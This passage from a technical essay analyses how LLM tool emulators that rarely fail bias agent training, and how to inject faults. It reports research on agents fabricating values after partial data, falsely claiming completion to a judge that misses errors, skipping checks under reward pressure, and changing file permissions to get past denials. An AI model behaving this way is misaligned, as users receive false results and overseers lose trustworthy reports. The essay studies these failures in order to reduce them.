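Castellani and colleagues compared the emulator with running code from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are programs with fixed behaviour. They gave the emulator the same starting data as the programs and made 161 calls to 20 tools. The emulator matched the programs on 151 calls (94%), including every call to 14 of the tools. Most mismatches came from the order of validation, for example whether a tool verifies the login before or after the arguments. This comparison is the strongest of the three checks because the correct outcome comes from running the program, not from interpreting the specification.

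The judge's figures are harder to interpret because Castellani and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 94% in one place and 86.2% in another, without explaining the difference. Of the mistakes, 58.3% were errors returned for valid calls, 31.5% had the right status but a wrong or malformed payload, and only 10.0% were successes on calls that should have failed. These shares give a success bias of about −3 percentage points if accuracy was 94% and about −7 if it was 86.2%, so SynthTools was too strict on these tests.

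That result does not extend to service failures, because none of the four kinds of call tests for them. One generated tool, which analyses product images, documents the error "Image processing failed" and describes it as a technical error. A real service would sometimes return that error for a valid image. In the SynthTools tests, a valid call has to succeed, so the same response would count as an invented error. An emulator that never produced a service failure could therefore get a perfect score.

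SynthTools also shows why an audit should cover the whole training setup, not just the emulator. Castellani and colleagues consider the judge's strictness harmless because the system can regenerate a rejected response, whereas an undetected false success would end up in the data. They also removed tools that the emulator handled badly, which cut the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. Both steps change the mix of errors that reaches the agent. If the judge treats every error on a valid call as a mistake, regeneration would also remove any realistic timeouts the emulator wrote.

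Gecko makes the opposite error, accepting some invalid calls. Zhang and colleagues tested Gecko's argument validator on single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use, with three language models doing the semantic checks. The validator accepted every valid call and caught every syntactic error, such as a missing argument or a wrong type. But it caught only 71% of semantic errors with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B.

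So 29–37% of calls with semantic errors receive a normal response, and no false errors offset them. If 40 calls in 1,000 had semantic errors, about 12 to 15 would become false successes, which would bias the success rate upward by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. That is small compared with the bias from missing outages in the worked audit, but it comes entirely from mistakes that the agent made and should learn from.

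Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this kind of count. When Zhang and colleagues removed the validator, GPT-4o's accuracy on multi-turn tasks with Gecko's help fell only from 72.0% to 70.5%. A developer who looked only at the task score could easily miss that the emulator had stopped rejecting faulty calls.

### Failures that follow from code and state

Emulators do much better at reproducing failures when they have all the relevant information. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 calls from 167 executable environments. For each call, a language model received the full stored state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code. The model had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. Liu and colleagues compared both with what happened when they ran the code.

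In 20 of the 400 cases, the tool returned an error and changed nothing. Six of the seven models reproduced the exact error text in 80–95% of these cases. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 15% because of a formatting mismatch. The tools return each error in a structure with a status field and a message field, and the model returned only the message. All seven models correctly predicted no state change in all 20 cases.

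Exact matching is stricter than an audit of outcomes requires. A response with one different word counts as a miss even if it reports the same error. The six models missed between one and four cases each, so these counts are upper limits on their false successes. The sample is also small, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that matches 18 of 20 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97% for its match rate, and only three cases separate the best model from the worst.

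Still, the result fits the view that missing information accounts for many false successes in ordinary emulators. These models had no strong tendency to turn errors into successes when the code and state showed that a call should fail.

The benchmark's 20 failures all follow from something in the prompt, such as a condition in the code that the stored data does not meet. A model can work out these errors by reading the code carefully, but the benchmark does not test outages, which leave no such evidence. It also can't measure whether a model produces failures at a realistic rate, because Liu and colleagues chose the number of failure cases.

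*EnvSimBench* shows that a model's response often looks fine even when the model gets the stored data wrong, an error that an audit of single responses would miss. When a call changed stored data, the models got the complete new state right in only 10–23% of cases, and they did worst when many values had to change. Some of those errors involve values such as timestamps, which nobody could predict without running the code. When a call changed at least three values and the model predicted the new state incorrectly, four of the models still wrote the exact response text in 50–64% of cases.

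A wrong state can cause a false success later. Suppose an emulator correctly confirms a refund but fails to mark the order as refunded. If the customer asks again, a real service would reject the second refund, but the emulator would approve it because the order is still marked as not refunded. The replay in step 3 would not detect this error, because it supplies the recorded history before each call. Developers therefore need a second test in which the emulator builds on its own responses for a whole rollout.

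### Replaying whole plans

Ni and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the board game Diplomacy instead of APIs. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and a rules engine then carries out all the orders at once. Ni and colleagues replaced the engine with a language model that predicted the next board, and used DipNet, an existing game-playing program, to choose the agent's orders.

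Each game began from one of 500 positions and lasted ten phases. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. Ni and colleagues recorded the success rate in the games emulated by the language model, then replayed the same orders in the real engine against opponents who responded to the true board. They tested one version in which the model received everyone's orders and another in which it received only the agent's and had to predict what the other players would do.

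| Model | Agent's orders only: inside model | Agent's orders only: replayed | All orders: inside model | All orders: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

With only the agent's orders, plans succeeded far more often in every model than in the engine. With all the orders, the gap shrank to 5 points for the two fine-tuned models and disappeared or reversed for the other two. GPT-6-Luna's score of 18.2% is low partly because some games ended early when it produced an invalid board, and these counted as failures.

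The replay exaggerates how optimistic the models were. The agent chose its orders for an imagined board, and some of them were useless or illegal once the real board differed. Games that the same agent played directly in the engine are a fairer comparison, because it could react to what happened. In those games, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. Compared with that rate, three of the four models were still too optimistic by about 18 percentage points, while GPT-6-Luna was slightly pessimistic.

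This experiment is only partly comparable to tool emulation. An opponent's move differs from a server outage, and the experiment doesn't show that a language model would overstate the success of API calls by a similar amount. But the general pattern carries over. The models were too favourable when the outcome depended on information missing from the prompt, and much less so once they had it.

Developers can also use this method if they have an executable environment for even a few tools. They can run an agent on the same tasks with the emulator and with the real code, and compare how often it completes them. They can also replay the emulated calls in the real code and look for the first call with a different outcome, which shows where the emulator went wrong. The executable environment has to include service failures such as timeouts, because otherwise the comparison won't reveal that the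 emulator leaves them out.

### Why human raters can miss the bias

Some developers ask people whether emulated responses look real. For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues ran what they called a "Turing test". They made the same call to the real and emulated versions of 70 public APIs, then showed three annotators the pairs of responses with a description of each API. The annotators judged which response seemed more real overall, which followed the documented format better, and which better fulfilled the request.

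The annotators could not reliably tell emulated responses from real ones. They often declared a tie, and otherwise tended to pick the emulated response as more realistic. A human evaluator also checked 50 emulated responses and found that 90% reasonably followed the documentation, 6% did not, and 4% were unclear.

This is good evidence that the emulator writes convincing responses, but we can learn almost nothing from it about success bias. All 70 APIs were available when Guo and colleagues sampled them, so the annotators had little opportunity to notice that the emulator was leaving out outages.

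Including failed calls would not have been enough, because two of the three questions favour successful responses. In the refund example, an annotator who has only the API's description will probably decide that a refund confirmation fulfils the request better than "order not found" and fits the documented format more closely, so the emulator would win the comparison because it invented a refund.

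Tests of variety can also overlook missing failures. Guo and colleagues made five different calls to each of 60 emulated APIs and found that only 2 ever gave the same response twice. They took this as a sign of healthy diversity, which it is for working services. But a service that is down returns the same error to every call, so an emulator that reproduced outages faithfully would score worse on this measure.

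Human raters can still help if they read the emulated responses to calls that failed in reality, without seeing the real outcome, and label each one as a success, an error or an empty result. The developer then compares those labels with the log. This also catches responses like the status code 200 with an error message inside, which an automatic count would misclassify. To judge failure rates, raters would need to see a few hundred responses from one service together, along with its usual rate of timeouts and refusals, and a simple count would take less work.

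## What an agent learns when tools always succeed

When an emulator never times out or refuses a correct call, an agent trained by supervised fine-tuning gets no examples of recovery to imitate. An agent trained by reinforcement learning also gets a reason to stop checking results, because checking takes effort and never finds a problem.

### Transcripts without recoveries

Supervised fine-tuning makes the agent's side of each transcript more likely by reducing

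loss = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to action aₜ after history hₜ. The sum covers only histories in the training set. If none of them contains a timeout, training never compares good and bad reactions to one. The agent's reaction then depends on what the model learned earlier and on how it generalises from the cases it did see.

An agent can learn the wrong response to failures even if its training transcripts contain errors. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SimSAT, an Apple system in which a teacher model solves tasks with emulated tools and smaller models learn from its transcripts. The emulator returns an error if a call is malformed or clearly infeasible, such as deleting an item that earlier responses show does not exist. Its rules mention no other errors. An agent trained on these transcripts could reasonably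 learn that an error means its call was wrong. After a real outage, it might change arguments that were correct.

In one of SimSAT's two data-generation runs, 350 transcripts ended because of real failures, such as rate limits, in the service that hosted the teacher model. Lee and colleagues discarded these transcripts, which is sensible because the failures affected the teacher and not its tools. They also kept only transcripts that a judge model considered correct in at least two of three votes.

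An agent can still check its work in transcripts where every tool call succeeds. In one SimSAT example, the user wants every item over $20 removed from a food-delivery cart. The agent removes two items, reads "Item removed" twice, then lists the cart again and finds both gone. A model trained on this transcript may learn to check the cart after removing items, but it won't learn what to do if one is still there.

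### Situations that never occur

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, trains the agent only on its own rollouts. If no call ever times out, the rollouts contain no reactions to timeouts, so the rewards can't reinforce a good reaction.

Training without timeouts can still change how an agent reacts to them, because the same parameters control its behaviour everywhere. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues had trained on emulated airline and retail tasks. The model scored 2.0% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), compared with 39.9% for the original model. A change in output format may explain part of the drop, and the test did not specifically measure recovery from errors. But the result shows that training on a narrow set of tasks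 can coincide with a large loss of performance on others.

Some silent failures cannot occur with an emulator that keeps no record of state. For example, a list of 50 orders is truncated only if the service holds more than 50, but the emulator has no orders outside its responses. As long as later responses stay consistent, an agent in training is right to accept every plausible response. With a real service, the same policy would miss truncated and stale data.

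### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an agent can look up an order after issuing a refund to confirm that the refund went through. Let c be the cost of this check in reward, q the probability that the refund failed without any sign of it, and g the reward that the agent recovers by discovering the failure. Then

value of a check = qg − c

and the check breaks even at q = c / g. With c = 0.02 and g = 0.8, it pays only if more than 2.5% of refunds fail.

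At a real failure rate of 5%, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.02 = +0.02. With an emulator that never fails, the check is worth −0.02, so reinforcement learning will tend to remove it. Adding a small number of failures doesn't solve the problem, because at an emulated rate of 1% the check is still worth −0.012.

A separate check can lower an agent's reward or use up one of a limited number of steps. Both can happen in TRUSTEE, the training system from *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. It allows at most three rounds of tool calls by default, and a separate check takes one of them. Its judge also applies more criteria as tasks get harder, including "No unnecessary or wrong tool calls or steps". A rollout earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 if it meets only most of them, so if the judge penalised one check in 50 as unnecessary, a check would lower the reward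 by 0.02 on average. The curriculum reached its maximum difficulty, where all the criteria apply, about halfway through training.

By contrast, the rewards that Li and colleagues used don't explicitly penalize extra steps. If a check doesn't use up turns or text that the agent needs later, c is close to zero, and training doesn't directly discourage or reinforce the check.

The break-even formula makes several assumptions:

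- The check detects every failure and never raises a false alarm.
- The original response gives no hint about whether the call failed, so the agent must check all such calls or none.
- The gain g is an average that already includes the cost of recovery and the cases where recovery fails.
- The reward depends on what actually happened to the refund.

The first assumption is often false with an emulator. Lee and colleagues examined 469 emulated lookups whose correct answer depended on an earlier change, and a judge model rated only 88.7% of them valid and consistent with the history. An agent that checked its work would therefore get a wrong or inconsistent answer about 11% of the time. If a check detects a share d of failures, and raises a false alarm on a share f of successful calls at a cost of h each, its value becomes

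value of a check = dqg − f(1 − q)h − c

With d = 0.75, f = 0.11 and h = 0.1, the break-even failure rate rises from 2.5% to about 5.1%. A check that would be worthwhile with a real service could then reduce reward in training, even if the emulator reproduced the real 5% failure rate.

The second assumption matters because a good agent shouldn't check everything. If checking a weather report recovers only 0.1, the tool must fail 20% of the time for the check to be worth the same effort. Training can teach an agent which results to check only if each tool fails about as often as it does in real use.

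GRPO can also discourage a check that raises the average reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose nothing fails, 16 rollouts all complete a task, and half of them include a check. The rewards are 0.98 with the check and 1.00 without it. The standard deviation is only 0.01, so the checking rollouts get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

At a 5% failure rate, all eight unchecked refunds succeed in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and those groups penalise the check at full strength. If one unchecked refund fails, that rollout earns 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 0.19, and the check's average lead is only about 0.4. Overall, these updates would discourage the check, even though it adds 0.02 to the average reward. This is an extreme case. The distortion is much smaller if many rollouts fail for other reasons, because the standard deviation then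 stays large in every group.

### A judge that reads the emulator's responses

The remaining assumption is that the reward depends on what really happened. In many emulated setups, the judge's only record of what happened is what the emulator wrote. One judging prompt that Li and colleagues used tells the judge to look for evidence in the interaction history rather than accept an agent's claim that the task is finished. That is good advice with real tools, but with an emulator, the evidence for a completed refund is the emulator's own "processed" message.

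TRUSTEE's judge reads the complete rollout, along with the user's intent and the tools the agent was expected to use. One criterion penalises invented facts and outputs. This criterion could catch an agent that reports a refund number found in none of the tool responses, but the judge has no evidence against a refund number the emulator invented.

Let v be the probability that the judge notices an undetected failure and withholds the reward. A check now recovers g only in those cases, so its value is qvg − c:

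| Failure rate | Judge notices every failure (v = 1) | Judge notices half (v = 0.5) | Judge notices none (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2.5% | 0 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| 5% | +0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |
| 10% | +0.060 | +0.020 | −0.020 |

In the last column, the check is not worthwhile at any failure rate, so a developer who adds silent failures to the emulator also has to give the judge information about them.

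The same reward can favour false claims after a failure that the agent can see. Suppose a refund times out, the agent can't complete it, and the judge gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. An honest report scores 0, but a claim that the refund went through scores 1 whenever the judge misses the error, so the false claim scores higher on average. As with the filter on training transcripts, the judge has to accept an honest report of failure to fix this.

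### Four habits

These mechanisms predict four habits, which call for different tests and remedies.

| Habit | Refund example | How training could encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped verification | The agent reads "processed" and never looks up the order | Checks cost reward and never find a failure |
| False claim of completion | The call times out, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is done | Rollouts that earned a reward ended by announcing success |
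| Blind retry | The agent repeats the refund after a lost reply, or keeps repeating it after a denial | The transcripts show retries that work and none that are pointless or harmful |
| Fabrication | The agent gives the customer an invented refund number | Every lookup in training returned something to report |

An agent that doesn't verify a tool's response may falsely claim that a task is complete, but it is then repeating the tool's false response. If it claims completion after an explicit error, the problem is different, because it already had the evidence and ignored it. Looking up the order would help in the first case but might not in the second.

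Blind retrying is the habit an agent is least likely to learn from tools that always succeed, because an agent that never sees an error has no reason to retry. It is more likely to learn this from an emulator that occasionally produces false errors. Li and colleagues ran their emulator at a temperature of 1.0, so an identical call could fail once and succeed the next time.

### Fabrication when tools fail

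Kaynar and colleagues tested how existing agents behave when tools fail. They built a test environment with eight tools, including a real file system, a database, a local web server and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks that take two to seven tool calls, each with a known answer and a way around the fault.

Each faulted run injects one of nine fault types into one call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient, and a retry succeeds half the time. The other faults persist for the whole run. Four agents attempted every compatible combination of task and fault three times, which gave 2,100 faulted runs.

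A language model compared each final answer with the known answer and graded it as correct, fabricated, or an honest failure. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values. A run counted as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no answer.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
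| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got almost as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A model can therefore recover often and still fabricate in the remaining cases.

The type of fault also mattered a great deal:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
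|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data produced the most fabrication in every agent. The 38.3% rate may understate the risk, because the fault never occurred in 17 of these 324 runs and changed nothing in another 84, for instance when the response had only one row. If every fabrication came from the other 223 runs, the rate for those runs was about 56%.

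Another experiment kept the task, tool and timing fixed and changed only the response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid empty result and 16.0% after a denial. This experiment gives better evidence than the table that the content of the response drives fabrication, because the faults in the table often affected different tasks. The effect was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) and small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%).

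Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds an answer on it. When the fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. Across persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This difference doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because partial data looks like a success and gives the agent no reason to retry.

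The high rate of honest failure under denied permissions is partly due to the test's rules, which normally kept agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a real company, an agent that changes permissions to get past a denial could be a security problem.

The grading seems fairly reliable. Two judge models agreed on 94% of the three-way outcomes, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed on only 67% of finer descriptions of behaviour, such as retry loops or drifting from the task, with a kappa of 0.58. All the judges were Claude models, so they may make some of the same errors.

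A bigger weakness is that the published results cover only the faulted runs, although the agents also did clean runs. Any wrong value counts as fabrication, so some cases may be ordinary mistakes that the agent would have made without a fault, and the fabrication rate in clean runs would show how many.

### What reduced fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that watches the agent and can send it corrections. After an error appears, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step for problems such as pointless retries. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the key values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple sums, averages and counts. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor prompts the agent to restate it. A language model then checks whether the agent answered the right question.

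The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's help rather than the checks. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a truncated response contains no error to trigger the step-by-step review. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The final check can also miss truncation, since a total calculated from half the rows agrees with those rows.

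Telling the agent to report missing data and never invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help when the data was partial. Removing the agent's written reasoning increased fabrication to 25.6% and left the share of correct answers almost unchanged.

### Whether emulated training is the cause

None of this shows that training on emulated tool responses causes fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues tested existing models and did not examine how developers had trained them. Removing written reasoning changed the fabrication rate by eight percentage points without retraining, so how an agent responds to faults also depends on how it is run. An agent could also fabricate because an earlier stage of training rewarded confident guesses, or because it fails to detect that data is missing.

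To link the behaviour to emulated responses, researchers need to compare agents that differ only in their training. Li and colleagues come closest on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They started with one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further with reinforcement learning, once in the real OfficeBench environment and once with an emulator.

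| Training | Tasks with two apps | Tasks with three apps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Emulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The emulator did better by 4 to 6 points. That difference may be partly noise, since Lee and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 6.6 points between repeated runs of the same model on this benchmark.

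Li and colleagues attribute the lead to better error messages. In their example, the real environment returns a short, fixed failure message, while the emulator explains that a meeting would overlap with a lunch break, so the agent can choose another time. This helps the agent learn, but a service that returns only an error code won't offer the same help. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of how errors are worded from the effect of how often they occur, and it doesn't include a test with timeouts or refusals.

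The earlier comparison of equal amounts of real and emulated transcripts has a similar limitation. The emulated transcripts contained new tasks and came from different models, so the tool responses were only one of several differences.

None of these comparisons isolates success bias, but an experiment by Lee and colleagues on a different question shows how one could. They ran the same data pipeline with two emulators, only one of which could see earlier calls and responses. That emulator led to better agents in all 28 combinations of model and test, by 3 to 27 points. To test success bias, researchers could make one emulator fail correct calls at the real service's rate, make the other always succeed, and compare the resulting agents under faults. Experiments that train agents on both clean and perturbed tool responses, such as Bench2Robust, come closer to this design.

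### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

The best argument against worrying too much about success bias is that emulated training often works very well. These are some of the reported gains:

| Source | Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | τ²-Bench, airline and retail | 36.9% | 58.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench, airline and retail | 23.8% | 51.0% |
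| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, normal tasks | 25.2% | 74.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, challenge tasks | 15.4% | 65.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | OfficeBench, three apps | 46.4% | 60.0% |
| *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* | Qwen3-8B-Base | BFCL, one single-turn part | 8.4% | 83.9% |
| *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* | Qwen3-8B | BFCL, multi-turn | 39.9% | 46.4% |

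AppWorld tests agents on tasks across nine everyday apps with real code and stored data. The gains there are especially impressive because none of these apps appeared in the training data. But the gains come partly from the teacher model, which scored 86.5% on the normal tasks and 81.9% on the challenge tasks. When Lee and colleagues removed the teacher's written reasoning from the transcripts, the trained model's scores fell by 18 to 21 points.

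TRUSTEE uses only an 8-billion-parameter model to write the tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and judge the results. Its largest gains were on a base model that could barely call tools before training. Qwen3-8B could already call tools, and its 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlapped on all six reported tests, though only slightly on the multi-turn test (36.5–43.3% before, 42.9–49.8% after).

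These results show that agents can learn from emulated responses how to choose tools, fill in arguments and carry out long tasks. They provide much less evidence about how agents handle service failures. None of the three papers describes timeouts, outages or rate limits in its benchmarks, or reports separate scores for them. Li and colleagues say that τ²-Bench emphasises error recovery, but a benchmark can test this with invalid calls alone. The errors they describe in the OfficeBench comparison come from conflicts in the data, such as overlapping appointments. Like Lee and colleagues, they also excluded unsolvable OfficeBench tasks, so neither paper's OfficeBench scores show whether an agent would admit that it could not finish a task.

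Kaynar and colleagues reviewed agent benchmarks including AppWorld, AgentBench and τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-Bench), and found that none controls which faults occur, how long they last, or whether another route is available. A service could still fail by accident, but the score wouldn't distinguish an agent that handled the failure well from one that never encountered it.

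## How to specify the faults

If an emulator never makes a correct call fail, its developer can add failures deliberately, which is called fault injection. The developer has to decide where in the tool loop to inject faults, which faults to inject and how often, how long they last, and how a failed call affects the stored data.

### Where the fault enters

The simplest option is an instruction in the emulator's prompt, such as:

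> For about 5% of valid calls to `refund_order`, chosen at random, return `503: service temporarily unavailable` and leave the stored data unchanged.

A program that intercepts each call before it reaches the emulator can apply nearly the same rule:

```
if tool == "refund_order" and rng.random() < 0.05:
    return {"error_code": 503, "error_message": "Service temporarily unavailable"}
return emulator(call, state)
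```

Only the program reliably fails 5% of calls. The emulator writes each response separately and has no random number generator, so its failure rate depends on how strongly the model reacts to the instruction. The program can also return the 503 error for invalid calls, because it does so before anything checks the arguments, as an overloaded server might. The prompt limits the error to valid calls.

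A program can also alter the response after the emulator has written it, for example by cutting a list of 120 orders to the first 50. This suits silent failures, which start from a correct response. The program should save the full list and show it to the emulator in later steps. Otherwise the emulator will treat the 50 orders as the complete record, and an agent that looks for the missing ones won't find them.

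These methods can be combined, with a program deciding that a call fails and the emulator writing the error.

| Method | Control over rates | Realism | Reproducibility | Effect on stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Weak | Error can fit the call and the history | Low | Depends on the emulator's own bookkeeping |
| Program before the emulator | Exact | Fixed messages, unless the developer varies them | High, with a saved seed | None, unless the program adds one |
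| Program after the emulator | Exact | Altered response keeps the service's format | Same fault, but the response may vary | Call takes effect as normal |
| Program chooses, emulator writes | Exact, if the emulator complies | Error can fit the call and the history | Same fault, but the wording may vary | Developer must specify it |

### Failures requested in the prompt

Developers have used prompts to steer emulators since at least 2023, when Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses GPT-4 to emulate tools and look for risky behaviour by agents. One version, the adversarial emulator, has instructions to create situations in which the agent is likely to cause harm. This helps find risks, but it ties the difficulties to the agent's weaknesses, whereas real server outages don't depend on the agent's plan.

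CRITICTOOL's emulator writes a service failure only on request, so Huang and colleagues control whether a failure occurs but not which type. Their prompt also lets the emulator fill in either the error field or the response field, but not both, so it has no clear way to report a partial failure, such as 2 of 10 emails failing to send.

Other prompts specify failures more generally. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) requires the emulator to reproduce "the errors and failures the real environment would produce", using rules and examples reconstructed from recorded sessions. The recordings can show what an error looks like and which conditions cause it, but such an instruction leaves the frequency of timeouts up to the model.

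Moonshot AI used an emulator to create training data for its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the emulator updates its state after every call and uses "controlled stochasticity" to produce successes, partial failures and edge cases. The report gives no failure rates and doesn't specify whether a program or the model chooses the outcome. Moonshot kept only the rollouts that met each task's success criteria, which may have removed some of the simulated failures.

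The best evidence on prompted failures comes from a simulation of people and shops. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had an agent manage two human workers in Cairo who bought parts and built desk lamps. Ahmed and Khalil then simulated this setup, with a language model playing the workers, the shops and the city. In an early version, the model made the world too easy, and an agent met its target with an untested lamp design that worked every time.

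To correct this, Ahmed and Khalil counted the setbacks in the real project and told the model to reproduce them at the same rates. In the final ten trials, the 90% intervals for the simulated and real rates overlapped for six of eight kinds of setback. This is only modest evidence of accuracy, because some of the real rates come from only two to six cases. The other two kinds happened too often in the simulation. All 44 simulated long car rides ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in reality.

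The workers' own mistakes were a harder problem. When the model chose them, all nine mistakes were late reports or detours of a few minutes, which wasted less time than the real workers' mistakes typically did. Ahmed and Khalil therefore had a program use the real counts to decide at random when a worker makes a mistake and what kind, while the model only acts it out. A prompt with measured rates can produce plenty of failures, but the model may still get their frequency or severity wrong.

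### Failures chosen by a program

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has an experimental feature in which a program checks each tool call before the emulator responds. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the developer gives each tool a list of rules, and the program returns the error or fixed response set by the first rule that applies. Each rule can have a probability, a random seed, a delay of up to 120 seconds, and a condition on the arguments. If no rule applies, a language model writes the response, using the tool's specification and a record of what earlier calls created. The model returns a "not found" error if the agent asks for something that no earlier call created.

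Because ADK checks the rules in order, the total failure rate is lower than the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a developer lists a 503 error at 20%, followed by a rate-limit error at 20%. The rate-limit rule applies to 20% of the remaining 80% of calls, or 16% of the total, so the tool fails 36% of the time instead of 40%.

A seed makes the random draws repeatable, so a developer can test different agents on the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* compares recovery methods with matched fault schedules for this reason. However, agents soon make different calls, so a fault scheduled for the fifth call may hit a lookup in one rollout and a refund in another. Assigning the fault to the first call to `refund_order` instead makes the comparison fairer. In training, each rollout should have a new seed, because otherwise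 the agent could learn which call in which task will fail.

Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, lets developers inject faults before or after a call. In its *Chaos Testing*, timeouts and network errors cancel the call, while other faults let the tool run and then shorten text, remove fields or replace values with garbage. Both kinds also work with emulated tools. But garbage values imitate a silent failure poorly, because an agent can often see that something is wrong.

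*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more convincing approach, an Amazon framework that adds faults to existing benchmarks. The framework changes values by 10–25% or backdates a status from "delivered" to "pending". The altered response looks normal, so the agent has to compare it with another source to discover the fault.

If a program chooses the fault and the emulator writes the response, the instruction for a single call can be specific: "This call fails because the account may not issue refunds. Write the error that the service would return. No refund has been issued." The developer needs to check that the response contains the error, especially if the emulator's main prompt encourages successful responses.

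That check can leave out some details. The grading prompt for emulated command-line tools in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) requires the success or failure status and the type of error to match the real response, but session-specific data only has to be reasonable and in a valid format.

Documenting the service's error codes and messages in the tool's specification also helps. Castellani and colleagues traced most of their emulator's mistakes on valid calls to specifications that didn't explain how to handle a case, so the emulator had to make up the behaviour.

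### Which faults, and how often

The best source of failure rates is the real service's logs, limited to correct calls and broken down by tool and type of failure. Published figures are rough substitutes. About 40% of the public APIs that Guo and colleagues tested failed, excluding parsing errors, but that figure mostly reflects how many of those APIs were broken rather than how often a working API fails.

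*Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports that 24,510 of 177,700 tool responses to agents' calls, or 13.8%, were errors across nine public benchmarks. This probably overstates the rate of service failures, because agents also get errors for their own mistakes. Benchmark tools may also fail at different rates from live services.

The effect of a per-call rate depends on how many calls the agent makes. If each of n calls fails independently with probability p,

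share of rollouts with at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per call, 12 calls give 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. To work backwards from a target share,

p = 1 − (1 − target share)^(1/n)

For a target of 30% and 12 calls, p = 1 − 0.7^(1/12) ≈ 2.9%.

| Failure rate per call | Where the rate comes from | Rollouts of 12 calls with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Illustrative reliable service | 1.2% |
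| 2.9% | Target of 30% of rollouts | 30% |
| 5% | Illustrative unreliable service | 46% |
| 13.8% | All errors in *Agent-Reflex* | 83% |
| 40% | Faults injected by Chen and colleagues | 99.8% |

Chen and colleagues describe their 40% as a severe stress test and "not an estimate of real API failure rates".

The formula is less accurate when rollouts vary in length. If half the rollouts have 4 calls and half have 20, a 5% fault rate per call affects about 41% of rollouts, although the average is still 12 calls. A developer who needs an exact share can pick the rollouts first and then choose a tool to fail in each.

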